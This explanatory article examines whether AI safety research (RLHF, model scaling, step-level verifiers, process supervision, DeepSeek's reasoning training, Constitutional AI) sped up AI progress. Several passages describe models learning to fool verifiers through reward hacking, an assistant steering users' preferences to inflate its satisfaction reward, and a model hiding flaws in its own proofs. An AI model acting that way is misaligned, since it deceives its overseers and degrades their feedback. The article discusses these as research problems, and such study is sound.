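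They still disagreed about how much sooner the extra money would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of intellectual work. Christiano guessed that a 2–5% rise in investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure, since raising a year's budget by 2–5% pays for one to two and a half more weeks of work at the same rate, and each extra dollar tends to buy less progress than the last. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

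Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He expected much of the new money to go straight into building AGI, so he counted each dollar as three to five times as effective as ordinary AI investment. He also allowed for the new money attracting more, and for a small chance that ChatGPT had transformed the race between companies.

Neither man wrote down a formula, but a simple one reproduces both answers. Purely as an illustration:

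$$W = w \times m \times r$$

$W$ is the number of weeks by which AGI arrives sooner. $w$ is the number of weeks sooner it would arrive with 2–5% more ordinary investment, $m$ is the multiplier for money aimed at AGI, and $r$ covers everything else, such as racing and follow-on investment. The table uses the middle of each range. Habryka gave no value for $w$, so the table uses Christiano's for both. For each man, $r$ is the value needed to reach his final answer.

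| Input | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| $w$: weeks from ordinary investment | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| $m$: multiplier for money aimed at AGI | 1 | 4 |
| $r$: everything else | 1.7 | 2 |
| $W$: total weeks | 2.5 | 12 |

Nearly all of the gap comes from the multiplier. Without it, Habryka would get three weeks, well inside Christiano's range. He had little basis for the multiplier, having earlier guessed, more or less at random, that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up AGI a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research. If that is right, and all the new money went into AGI research, a multiplier of four implies that about a sixth of ordinary AI investment did too. That seems possible, because the investment total is broad enough to include Tesla and government programmes. Christiano's implied multiplier of one is probably too low for such a broad total, although Habryka's assumption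 that so much of the new money went towards AGI is generous.

These figures are for the release of ChatGPT, and RLHF accounts for only part of its effect. Habryka attributed at least half of the effect to RLHF, or at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have caused much the same stir if it had been tuned on good dialogues instead of with RLHF, which would mean RLHF contributed very little.

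Christiano's "wild" guess was that his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period, and 0.3% of four years is about four days. He also guessed that this put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not the top ten.

### Would someone else have built it?

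All these estimates shrink if another company would soon have done the same thing. Christiano was sure someone would have built RLHF by the time it mattered commercially. His main example was John Schulman, who specialised in reinforcement learning and whose team, Christiano believed, had built ChatGPT. Christiano thought Schulman would have moved to language models after GPT-3 and found RLHF, or something equally good, without the earlier work.

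Habryka did not accept Schulman as an independent case, since Schulman had safety motives too. Habryka thought Schulman would have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to selling language models. Christiano doubted this, because Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka would have been impressed by an RLHF team at an organisation with no ties to Christiano or his colleagues. He said that no laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF pipeline between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he excluded Anthropic because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. He gave the interval as a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years.

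DeepMind did have an RLHF pipeline, however, which it used to train Sparrow, a chatbot it described in a September 2022 paper. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, co-wrote the paper, so Habryka could have excluded Sparrow for much the same reason as Anthropic. There may have been few independent pipelines only because few companies were yet selling a language model that needed one. Rivals adopted RLHF quickly after ChatGPT, but by then they were copying a published method that had already produced a famous success, so their speed is weak evidence of how long they would have taken to develop it themselves. Christiano also thought that if people had not adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would have been that cruder methods worked just as well. In that case, a similar product would have appeared at about the same time.

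Guesses about the length of the delay range from months to years, partly because people imagine different changes to history. Christiano expected that without ChatGPT's release, the public would have noticed AI's progress by the time of GPT-4, which came out less than four months after ChatGPT. Another forum participant thought Google and others were about six months from releasing their own chatbots. People who imagine a world without OpenAI guess several years.

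Habryka also accused RLHF's defenders of inconsistency, saying they had earlier justified the work on the grounds that it might well not happen without them. Christiano answered that he had always expected RLHF to happen, and that doing it early let safety researchers start sooner on whatever came next. He said the head start helped less than he had hoped, because the next methods, such as debate, in which models argue before a human judge, needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected before they did anything interesting. Researchers could have left RLHF to others and spent those years on methods that suited small models. Christiano found this the most convincing argument that early RLHF research had little impact, though it only reduces the estimated safety benefit and doesn't increase the estimated harm.

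### The overhang argument

Even if RLHF did speed things up, Christiano doubted that avoiding it would have done much good. Without a well-tuned chatbot, he argued, models would have kept improving while investors and the public underestimated them. This kind of unused potential is called an overhang. When people noticed it, spending would have jumped from a lower starting point and change would have been more abrupt. Christiano would rather the first transformative AI system cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, presumably because a developer already spending $10 billion has less room for a sudden tenfold increase. He also expected most useful safety research to happen on models close to the dangerous ones, which makes extra time early on less valuable. Overall, he thought these effects cancelled most of the benefit of going slower.

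OpenAI had long used a version of this argument about hardware. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Altman favoured AGI that arrived soon but had a slow "takeoff", the transition from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. The argument was that if AGI came later, more computing power would be available, and the first AGI systems could use it to improve or multiply very fast.

Christiano, who had left OpenAI in early 2021, thought this effect was real but did not think it excused the company. Commenting on *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), a post by Hilton, an OpenAI employee, he judged that reducing the hardware overhang had done more good than the extra direct research the safety community of five years earlier could have done if AI had advanced more slowly. But he thought other harms from faster progress were larger still, such as giving that community less time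 to grow. He wrote that OpenAI had meaningfully accelerated AI and had not adequately considered the downsides. He had been unsure about acceleration for years. In notes of an earlier conversation, the funder Open Philanthropy recorded his view that faster progress might leave society less prepared for advanced AI, but that there were enough considerations on the other side to leave him highly uncertain.

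*Steelmanning OpenAI's Short-Timelines Slow-Takeoff Goal* reduces the trade-off to whether another year of alignment research does more good than another year of growing overhang does harm. The answer depends on why the overhang grows, because an overhang builds up only when one ingredient of AI keeps advancing while the others don't. One forum participant pointed out that if everyone on Earth fell asleep for 20 years and then carried on, the takeoff would be no faster than before.

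In the late 2010s chips were arguably such an ingredient, because cryptocurrency miners and other buyers paid for better processors regardless of what happened in AI. Since ChatGPT, demand from AI companies has driven chip production, so moving fast uses up existing hardware but also causes more to be made. Lovely argues in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* that Altman's plans to expand the supply of chips would create more of the spare computing power he had given as a reason to hurry.

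The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rejects the argument on other grounds. Its answer to *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* is that racing would be "suicidal" because researchers are too far from solving alignment, and that a gradual takeoff is of little use to people who don't know what to do with the extra time.

The objection about chips is weaker against Christiano's version, which is about attention and spending. ChatGPT is an example of this version, since people had overlooked more than two years of progress and then reacted all at once. But OpenAI had been selling access to its tuned models for most of 2022 and this did not prevent the shock, so a useful product reduces this kind of overhang only if enough people see it.

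### Scaling up models so that feedback would work

The wish to train on feedback may be part of the reason pretrained models became so large. Dario Amodei, who co-led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, called RLHF on language models "the whole reason for scaling these models up" in a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders. He said the existing models were not smart enough for it. His co-founder Chris Olah added, and Amodei agreed, that OpenAI's safety team had done the scaling work partly because forecasts of AI progress would help people take safety seriously.

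Evidence from the time supports his account of the motive. In 2019 he told Hao that he wanted a language model that could have a meaningful conversation with people about their values. Christiano had tried feedback training on a language model in mid-2017, using an older type of neural network, but the results did not seem promising enough to scale up. In 2018 Irving started a bigger team at OpenAI to fine-tune language models, and it had to build much of the infrastructure for large models while others were building GPT-2.

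"The whole reason" cannot be right for OpenAI as a whole. The researcher Alec Radford had built GPT-1 before the safety team began working with him. Hao reports that Ilya Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling, Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to attempt the most ambitious project he could. Amodei had other motives too. He came to see larger language models as perhaps the fastest path to AGI, and he wanted OpenAI to get there before others and then delay release. For GPT-3, he insisted on using all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, although some colleagues argued for smaller steps.

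RLHF did not need a model as large as GPT-3, since InstructGPT later worked well at less than a hundredth of that size. The wish to use human feedback can therefore help explain why safety researchers took up language models and made them bigger than GPT-1, but it does not explain the leap to GPT-3 well. The more ambitious oversight methods explain that leap better because they turned out to need very large models, though Christiano had expected them to work on much smaller ones.

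In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Dario Amodei gave another safety reason for building large models. As models grow, they get steadily better at predicting text, but some abilities appear suddenly. His example was adding three-digit numbers, which a model with 5 billion parameters always gets wrong and one with 100 billion gets right 70 or 80% of the time. He thought such jumps might be a small-scale version of the abrupt changes that people fear from powerful AI, and that researchers could study them in advance.

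He also remarked that everyone now seemed to have a model like GPT-3, listing DeepMind, Google and, he thought, developers in China, South Korea and Israel. But those models came after GPT-3, which according to Hao convinced DeepMind to put more resources into language models, so they may not show that others would have scaled up anyway.

Christiano thought the main argument that safety researchers had done harm was that they had helped train language models. He considered this a better objection than the one about RLHF.

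### The case against Anthropic's founders

In 2025 Remmelt Ellen, who had supported research teams at the training programme AI Safety Camp, argued that the founders of Anthropic had in effect been "moderate accelerationists". He said they sped up AI first by scaling GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and again from 2021 by starting a competing company. Four of the seven founders had worked on a January 2020 paper on "scaling laws", which showed how predictably language models improve with more data, computing power and parameters. Ellen thinks publishing it drew competitors' attention to the most productive place to invest. By his count, within three years OpenAI's models had 1,000 times as many parameters and used 10,000 times as much computation.

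Ellen relies on Hao's reporting for what would have happened otherwise. Bill Gates was the only holdout on Microsoft's first $1 billion investment in OpenAI. The company's game-playing AI and robotic hand hadn't impressed him, but an enlarged GPT-2 won him over just enough in April 2019. Ellen argues that without that money, OpenAI might not have had the computing power for GPT-3. A Chinese AI researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised even $1 billion for such an expensive technology without a clear idea of its use. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and he gives Amodei's circle most of the credit for removing the obstacles.

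This is far more than Christiano's estimate of weeks. But Ellen is estimating how much sooner a chatbot arrived because OpenAI existed, while Christiano is estimating how much sooner AGI will arrive because OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bringing a chatbot forward by three years would not necessarily bring AGI forward by as much, because chips and algorithms would have improved in the meantime.

Ellen's evidence about Anthropic's products is weaker. The company had said it did not want to speed up capabilities, and it held back its first model in 2022. By April 2023, a leaked presentation to investors described a planned model ten times as capable as any existing one, at a cost of $1 billion over 18 months. Anthropic later introduced the first chatbot that could take in 100,000 tokens at once and the first agent that operated a web browser by itself. Ellen concedes that none of these products went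 far beyond the state of the art. He also acknowledges that his analysis is one-sided and that Sutskever was officially in charge of scaling at OpenAI.

One commenter granted that the release of GPT-3 had clearly sped up AI with no direct benefit to safety, but still thought it better that the model came early. The commenter argued that if OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had never existed, the leading developers would not care about catastrophic risk at all, and they would scale up later and faster on better chips. Ellen replied that the boom had pushed Nvidia and its suppliers to produce more and better chips. They eventually traced their disagreement to whether practical safety research at the leading companies can succeed. Ellen believes that nobody can keep a fully autonomous AI system safe in the long run. If that is true, the companies' founders sped up AI and gained nothing by it. If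 practical research can work, having cautious people at the front might be worth some acceleration.

Another commenter thought that anyone who did some alignment work was probably doing more good than harm. More than $600 billion a year was going into AI, by Ellen's own figure, and less than $0.2 billion into AI safety, and the commenter argued that it is much easier to double the smaller sum than to noticeably change the larger one. This is a reasonable defence of an engineer who joins Anthropic today, but a weaker defence of the founders, who made their choices when few companies were training large language models and a single project could change what the others did.

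### What later investment can show

That $600 billion is already above the top of Habryka's range for 2023. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also told US senators about the Stargate Project, a plan to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure, though this sum was announced, not spent. An extra $10 billion looks trivial next to such sums. On the other hand, the whole boom came after ChatGPT, which could lead people to credit ChatGPT with all of it.

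Even an exact total for 2026 investment would not show who was right, because it would be almost the same either way. If investment is growing by $100 billion a year, moving the whole boom five weeks earlier adds only about $10 billion to any one year. Moving it 16 weeks earlier, the top of Habryka's estimate, adds about $30 billion. Habryka's guess at a single year's investment had a range ten times as wide as that $30 billion, partly because he did not know how much of Google's revenue went back into AI.

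Even someone who isolated ChatGPT's effect on the total would have to divide it between RLHF, the base model and the free chat window, and separate it from the effects of GPT-4 and every later model that gave investors a new reason to spend. Christiano suggested asking instead how much spending ChatGPT brought forward, and by how long. The most useful evidence would be the release plans and schedules that Google and other companies had before they saw ChatGPT.

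## From checking reasoning steps to training reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. For the previous three years, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had been training models to check written reasoning, partly because they hoped this would make AI safer. If their work led to o1, the charge that safety research sped up AI becomes more serious, because reasoning models gained new abilities rather than just becoming easier to use.

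### A right answer with a wrong step

The research turns on a choice about what to reward. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give an example from a model they trained at DeepMind. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The model's solution, slightly shortened, was:

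1. He goes out 3 times a day and changes his mask 2 times each time, so he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day.
2. There are 2 days in a day, so he uses 6 × 2 = 12 masks every 2 days.
3. The final answer is 12.

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. Since 12 is right, the solution earns full marks, and training on that reward makes the model more likely to write similar solutions and repeat the claim that a day contains two days. A process reward depends on each step. Uesato and colleagues had people mark the first major mistake in a solution and counted every step from there on as incorrect, so only step 1 of this solution would earn a reward.

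A program can compare a final answer with an answer key, but nobody has an answer key for every step a model might write. Researchers therefore train reward models to predict the labels. An outcome reward model learns from solutions labelled by their final answers, and a process reward model learns from labelled steps. To score a whole solution with a process reward model, one can multiply the probabilities $p_i$ that it assigns to each of the $n$ steps being correct:

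$$S = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

If the model gives Tyrion's three steps 0.97, 0.10 and 0.90, his solution scores about 0.09. A solution with three sound steps at 0.95 each scores 0.86, even though both reach the answer 12.

### Picking the best of many solutions

A model or program that judges correctness in this way is called a verifier. The simplest way to use one is to have a language model write many solutions and keep the one the verifier scores highest. Suppose the model solves a problem 5% of the time. The chance that 100 independent attempts include at least one correct solution is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%, so a perfect verifier would raise the success rate on that problem from 5% to 99.4% without further training. Real verifiers help less because they sometimes give a wrong solution the highest score.

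Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues tested the idea at OpenAI in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They paid people to write GSM8K, a set of 8,500 arithmetic word problems that take two to eight steps and that a bright middle-school student could solve. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each one, and labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict those labels. On new problems, the verifier picked one of 100 solutions.

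A model with 6 billion parameters and a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that the gain was about the same as from making the model thirty times larger. The smaller model's performance improved up to about 400 sampled solutions per problem and then declined, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates as correct.

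They did the work to improve performance and scaling. They estimated that fine-tuning alone would need a model with $10^{16}$ parameters to solve 80% of the problems, and they wanted a method that scaled better. The paper gives no safety rationale, although Schulman co-wrote it and Habryka believed Schulman had safety motives.

### Using the verifier as a reward

Picking the best solution improves the output but doesn't change the model. To improve the model, developers can use the verifier's score as a reward. Uesato and colleagues did this with expert iteration. Their model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, the verifier picked the best, and the team fine-tuned the model on the chosen solutions and repeated the cycle. With a process reward model, they instead generated 96 candidates for each step and continued from the best.

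This training reduced the share of wrong answers on a single attempt from 41.1% to 31.2%, starting from a model that had learned from human solutions. It also gives the model many chances to learn how to fool the verifier, a problem called reward hacking. Best-of-100 selection can accidentally pick a solution that fools the verifier, but training makes the model produce such solutions more often.

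The DeepMind team used GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter model to compare supervising outcomes with supervising the process. In the most outcome-based version, they showed the model five worked examples and then trained it only on its own solutions that reached the right answer. Other researchers had introduced this method as the Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR. In the more process-based version, the model learned to imitate complete human solutions. People then checked the reasoning behind 200 correct answers from each system.

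| Training | How it picks among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
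| Human solutions, then outcome reward model as reward | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then process reward model as reward | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers alone produced nearly as many right answers as training to imitate people, and it needed only one to four tokens of labelling per problem instead of hundreds. The reasoning behind those answers was worse, but how much worse is uncertain because the people checking it often disagreed. The 19.8% in the first row could be anywhere from 7.9% to 31.7%, depending on whether a mistake counts when only one of two checkers sees it.

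The last two rows surprised the team, because a verifier trained only on final-answer labels did about as well as one trained on human step labels. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with final-answer labels, the kind it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad reasoning can produce results that people rate highly.

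Their argument for safety was about those other domains. Process supervision selects for reasoning that people can follow, which might help them notice when a system is using deception to get a good result. It also reduces the incentive to tamper with the feedback. An assistant trained to maximise its users' total satisfaction could learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its own, the assistant gets no credit for any later change in users' preferences. Arithmetic problems could not test either benefit, and the team said these arguments still needed evidence.

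### Let's Verify Step by Step

Six months later, OpenAI tried process supervision on a much larger scale. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 before its RLHF stage and MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K. Human labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. They supplied about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, compared with fewer than 10,000 labels in DeepMind's study. To get more from each label, OpenAI mostly showed labellers solutions that the current process reward model rated highly but that reached a wrong answer. In smaller experiments, this selection made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

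The process reward model got 78.2% of 500 test problems right when choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, discussed below, gives process supervision's advantage over outcome supervision as about 8%. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%.

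The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so this was not a clean comparison. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated it with smaller models, all trained on the same solutions, and used the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Process supervision again gave better results. They think DeepMind found no such advantage because it had too few step labels.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" called process supervision "inherently safer" because it "directly rewards an aligned chain-of-thought". Outcome supervision uses results as a stand-in for good behaviour, and a model might learn to exploit the flaws in that stand-in. The paper also reported that process supervision "in fact incurs a negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method performed better. The researchers hoped this would encourage developers to adopt process supervision, and noted that nobody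 knew whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

To critics, a negative alignment tax is a capabilities externality. By the end of the year, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) had listed process supervision among the techniques that raise a model's capabilities after pretraining. The experiment supports the performance claim better than the safety claim. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, so no model in the study learned to reason from process rewards. They showed that a process reward model is better at picking right answers, but they did not test whether training with one makes a model's reasoning safer.

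### The path to o1

Some of the same people worked on the 2021 paper, the 2023 paper and o1. Karl Cobbe was the first author of the 2021 paper and the contact for the 2023 one, and Vineet Kosaraju and Schulman worked on both. Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, and Sutskever joined them on the 2023 paper. Its acknowledgements include Uesato and Francis Song, who both worked on DeepMind's paper. OpenAI's credits for o1 include Cobbe, Kosaraju and Hunter Lightman.

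The claim that the same method carried over to reasoning models rests mostly on inference. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) states that the company trains its reasoning models to reason through reinforcement learning, and that they learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. It does not specify whether the reward comes from final answers, individual steps or a mixture. Lightman and colleagues had called reinforcement learning on the solution-writing model "a natural next step", so it is reasonable to guess that the same group took it. They could have rewarded individual steps, or used the automatic check of final answers that they were already using to grade their tests.

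The methods in the verifier papers also differ technically from o1. In best-of-N selection, the attempts are independent, so the model can't use the mistakes in one to improve another. A reasoning model can abandon a failed approach and try a different one within a single chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, with o1 on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition. GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems in one attempt and 13.4% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, while o1 solved 79.2%. A good verifier would have helped GPT-4o more than the vote did, but it could only have chosen among the solutions GPT-4o wrote.

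### DeepSeek's simpler recipe

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described how it trained a reasoning model in January 2025, four months after o1 appeared. The company started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and skipped supervised fine-tuning. In each round, the model wrote 16 answers to a question. A program rewarded each answer by comparing its final result with the known one or, for coding problems, by running the code on test cases. A second reward, weighted equally, went to answers that put the reasoning and the result in separate marked sections.

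The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is a cheaper relative of the PPO algorithm used in RLHF. It turns each answer's reward $r_i$ into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose all 16 answers have the correct format, and 4 are right and get a reward of 1 while the others get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

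The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went from solving 15.6% of the AIME problems to 77.9%. During training, its answers grew longer and it began to re-examine its work and try other approaches, although nobody had rewarded those habits directly. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The correctness reward depends only on the final answer, so the flawed solution to the Tyrion problem would have earned full marks for correctness.

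DeepSeek had also tried process reward models and dropped them for three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, since models label steps unreliably and people cannot label enough of them. Third, a learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", so developers have to keep retraining it. DeepSeek still found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers, the use Lightman and colleagues had tested. It also cautioned that its failure did not rule out building a reasoning model with this approach.

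Researchers were still making similar criticisms in 2026. *VeriGate* accepts that process reward models help a model learn which steps mattered, but argues that naively relying on them as the main reward is a problem. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* argues that these reward models bring back the opacity and vulnerability to gaming that RLVR had removed, and replaces them with step checks that a program can run.

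Outcome rewards did cause a problem of the kind Uesato and colleagues had predicted. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek blamed the mixing on its bilingual pretraining data. For the finished R1 model, it added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. That reduction was a small alignment tax, whereas Lightman and colleagues had found a negative one on mathematics.

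DeepSeek's success shows that a developer could build a reasoning model without step-level rewards. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened without OpenAI's work. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on web pages that included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and it might have learned some reasoning habits from them. To rule out imitation of o1, DeepSeek ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released in August 2024, the month before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version, so the skill did not depend on copying o1's reasoning. But competitors had already learned from o1 that large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought was worth paying for, and using an older model in the experiment does not remove that influence.

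### Learned verifiers return

RLVR needs questions with answers that a program can check, which excludes most mathematical proofs as well as problems that nobody has solved. Researchers who want to train on those need some other judge. (Judges for open-ended writing and advice raise further difficulties.)

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked whether a judge trained on easy problems could supervise work on hard ones, a small version of the scalable oversight problem. An OpenAI grant programme for aligning superhuman AI helped fund the study. The team trained reward models on step labels from Lightman and colleagues' dataset, using only the three easiest of the five levels of MATH, and then used the models to score solutions at all levels.

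The judges generalised well when used to pick among finished solutions, and they helped most on the harder problems. The largest model scored 52.5% on the whole test when a judge chose among 1,024 of its solutions, compared with at most 46% for a majority vote over 256. The judges helped less as a training reward. A smaller model fine-tuned on easy problems scored 12.2% on the hard ones. Reinforcement learning on the final answers of easy problems raised this to 14.1%. Adding the process reward model, and training on hard problems that only the reward model could score, raised it to 14.9%. The test had about 260 hard problems, so the last gain was about two problems.

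DeepSeek itself published a much stronger result ten months after reporting that it had given up on process reward models. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs, using a second model, the verifier, to judge them. Mathematicians first graded a sample of machine-written proofs, giving 1 to those that were complete and rigorous, 0.5 to those with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to those with fatal flaws. The verifier learned to list a proof's faults and predict its grade.

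A verifier could still earn the full reward by predicting the right grade for a bad proof while citing faults that didn't exist. The team therefore trained a "meta-verifier" to check whether the faults were real and justified the grade. After the meta-verifier's score was included in the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed just as accurate.

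The proof-writing model then had to produce a proof and an assessment of that proof. Provided the output had the right format, its reward was:

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,R_{\text{meta}}$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's grade for the proof, which is also $R_{\text{proof}}$, and $s'$ is the grade the model gave itself. $R_{\text{meta}}$ measures whether the faults the model listed were real. If the model writes a worthless proof and grades it as perfect, then $s = 0$ and $s' = 1$, and its reward is 0. If it grades the same proof as worthless and correctly explains why, its reward is 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment gets a reward of 1. The model therefore gets the highest reward by fixing its mistakes, and when it cannot fix them, it gets a higher reward for reporting them than for hiding them.

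As the proofs improved, the verifier needed harder examples to learn from. The team had it examine each new proof many times and used repeated meta-verification to decide which of its objections were sound. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates where the best human score was 90. For the hardest problems, the model kept a pool of proofs and revised them for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed 64 separate checks.

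So a learned verifier can work as the main reward at a high level of performance, if developers keep retraining it and have some way to check its criticisms. Oversight researchers had proposed something similar, because judging whether a criticism is sound is easier than finding the fault. But Shao and colleagues present their work as a way to get better at mathematics, and they do not cite Cobbe, Uesato or Lightman. DeepSeek knew of those three papers, since *DeepSeek-R1* cites them all, but how much they influenced the later verifier is unknown.

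### Whose ingredients?

R1-Zero's published recipe makes it possible to sort the ingredients of at least one reasoning model by where they came from.

| Ingredient | Main source | In R1-Zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning algorithms (PPO, then GRPO) | General reinforcement learning research | Yes, GRPO |
| Written chains of thought | Research on prompting and reasoning | Yes |
| Reward for a right final answer | Research on reasoning, such as STaR | Yes |
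| Reinforcement learning on large language models with a KL penalty | Research on human feedback, much of it motivated by safety | Yes |
| Learned verifier that picks among solutions | Cobbe and colleagues, for performance | No |
| Reward for each step | Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues, for both safety and performance | No |

Safety-motivated research contributed most through the work in the fourth row. Ziegler, Stiennon, Ouyang and their colleagues had shown that reinforcement learning could improve a large language model without ruining its prose, and R1-Zero kept a weak version of their KL penalty. But rewarding correct answers was a small further step, and researchers with no stated safety motive had already taken it in 2022 with STaR, which filtered a model's own solutions and trained it on the ones that reached the right answer.

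Step-level rewards are the easiest part of the earlier research to leave out when training reasoning models, even though that work looks like their most direct precursor. Uesato and colleagues had already tested the alternative, training on final answers, as a baseline. They found that it gave nearly as many right answers with far fewer labels, and recommended it where the result can be checked reliably. DeepSeek's method does this, rewarding final answers that can be reliably checked.

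OpenAI may be a different case. Its researchers built the verifiers, collected the step labels and then worked on o1, and they probably learned things about training models on mathematics that helped them build a reasoning model first. If so, oversight research brought o1 forward by some unknown amount, and o1 prompted competitors to copy it. DeepSeek's results suggest that the delay without this research would have been modest, since the necessary parts were already public by 2022 and the base models were improving anyway. DeepSeek's early attempts on smaller general-purpose models failed and its attempts on larger ones succeeded, which suggests that the quality of pretraining was the more important constraint.

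The same evidence limits how much credit safety researchers can claim. They recommended process supervision so that models would learn reasoning that people endorse. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model by rewarding right answers without supervising the reasoning, the approach that Uesato and Lightman and their colleagues had warned about.

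## Model critics and judges as a source of reward

DeepSeek could train R1-Zero on mathematics because a program could check the final answers. No program can check a business plan or medical advice this way. People can judge such work, but they are slow and become less reliable as it gets longer and more technical. A company that wants to train a model on these tasks therefore needs another model to judge the answers. Scalable oversight researchers also need such a model, to help people supervise work they can't assess alone. The same judge can serve both purposes, so a project's stated aim doesn't reliably show what it contributed.

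A model judge improves supervision only if it catches errors that people miss. One that just copies human ratings can still save a company a great deal of money, so it matters which kind a company has, and the judge's rate of agreement with human raters doesn't show this. If people overlook 30 of 100 errors, a judge that always agrees with them overlooks the same 30, while a judge that catches 20 of those is marked down for 20 disagreements. Researchers therefore need errors that they know about independently of the raters. They can plant mistakes in good answers, then count how many of the mistakes people find with and without the model's help, and how many false alarms the model raises.

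A judge that passes this test may still speed up AI, since a reward that penalizes more of a model's errors also trains a more capable model. The test only shows whether oversight also improved.

### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant at Anthropic to avoid harm without any human labels marking answers as harmful. In place of those labels they used a model's judgements, guided by short principles written in plain English. They started with a model that RLHF had made helpful and nothing else, so it went along with many harmful requests. The first stage turned its bad answers into better examples:

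1. The model answers a prompt written to provoke a harmful reply. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for it.
2. The researchers ask the model to criticise its answer according to a principle drawn at random. It writes that hacking into the network invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. They ask it to rewrite the answer to remove the problem. The new version advises against the hack and mentions the legal risk.
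4. After four rounds of critique and revision, they fine-tune a pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

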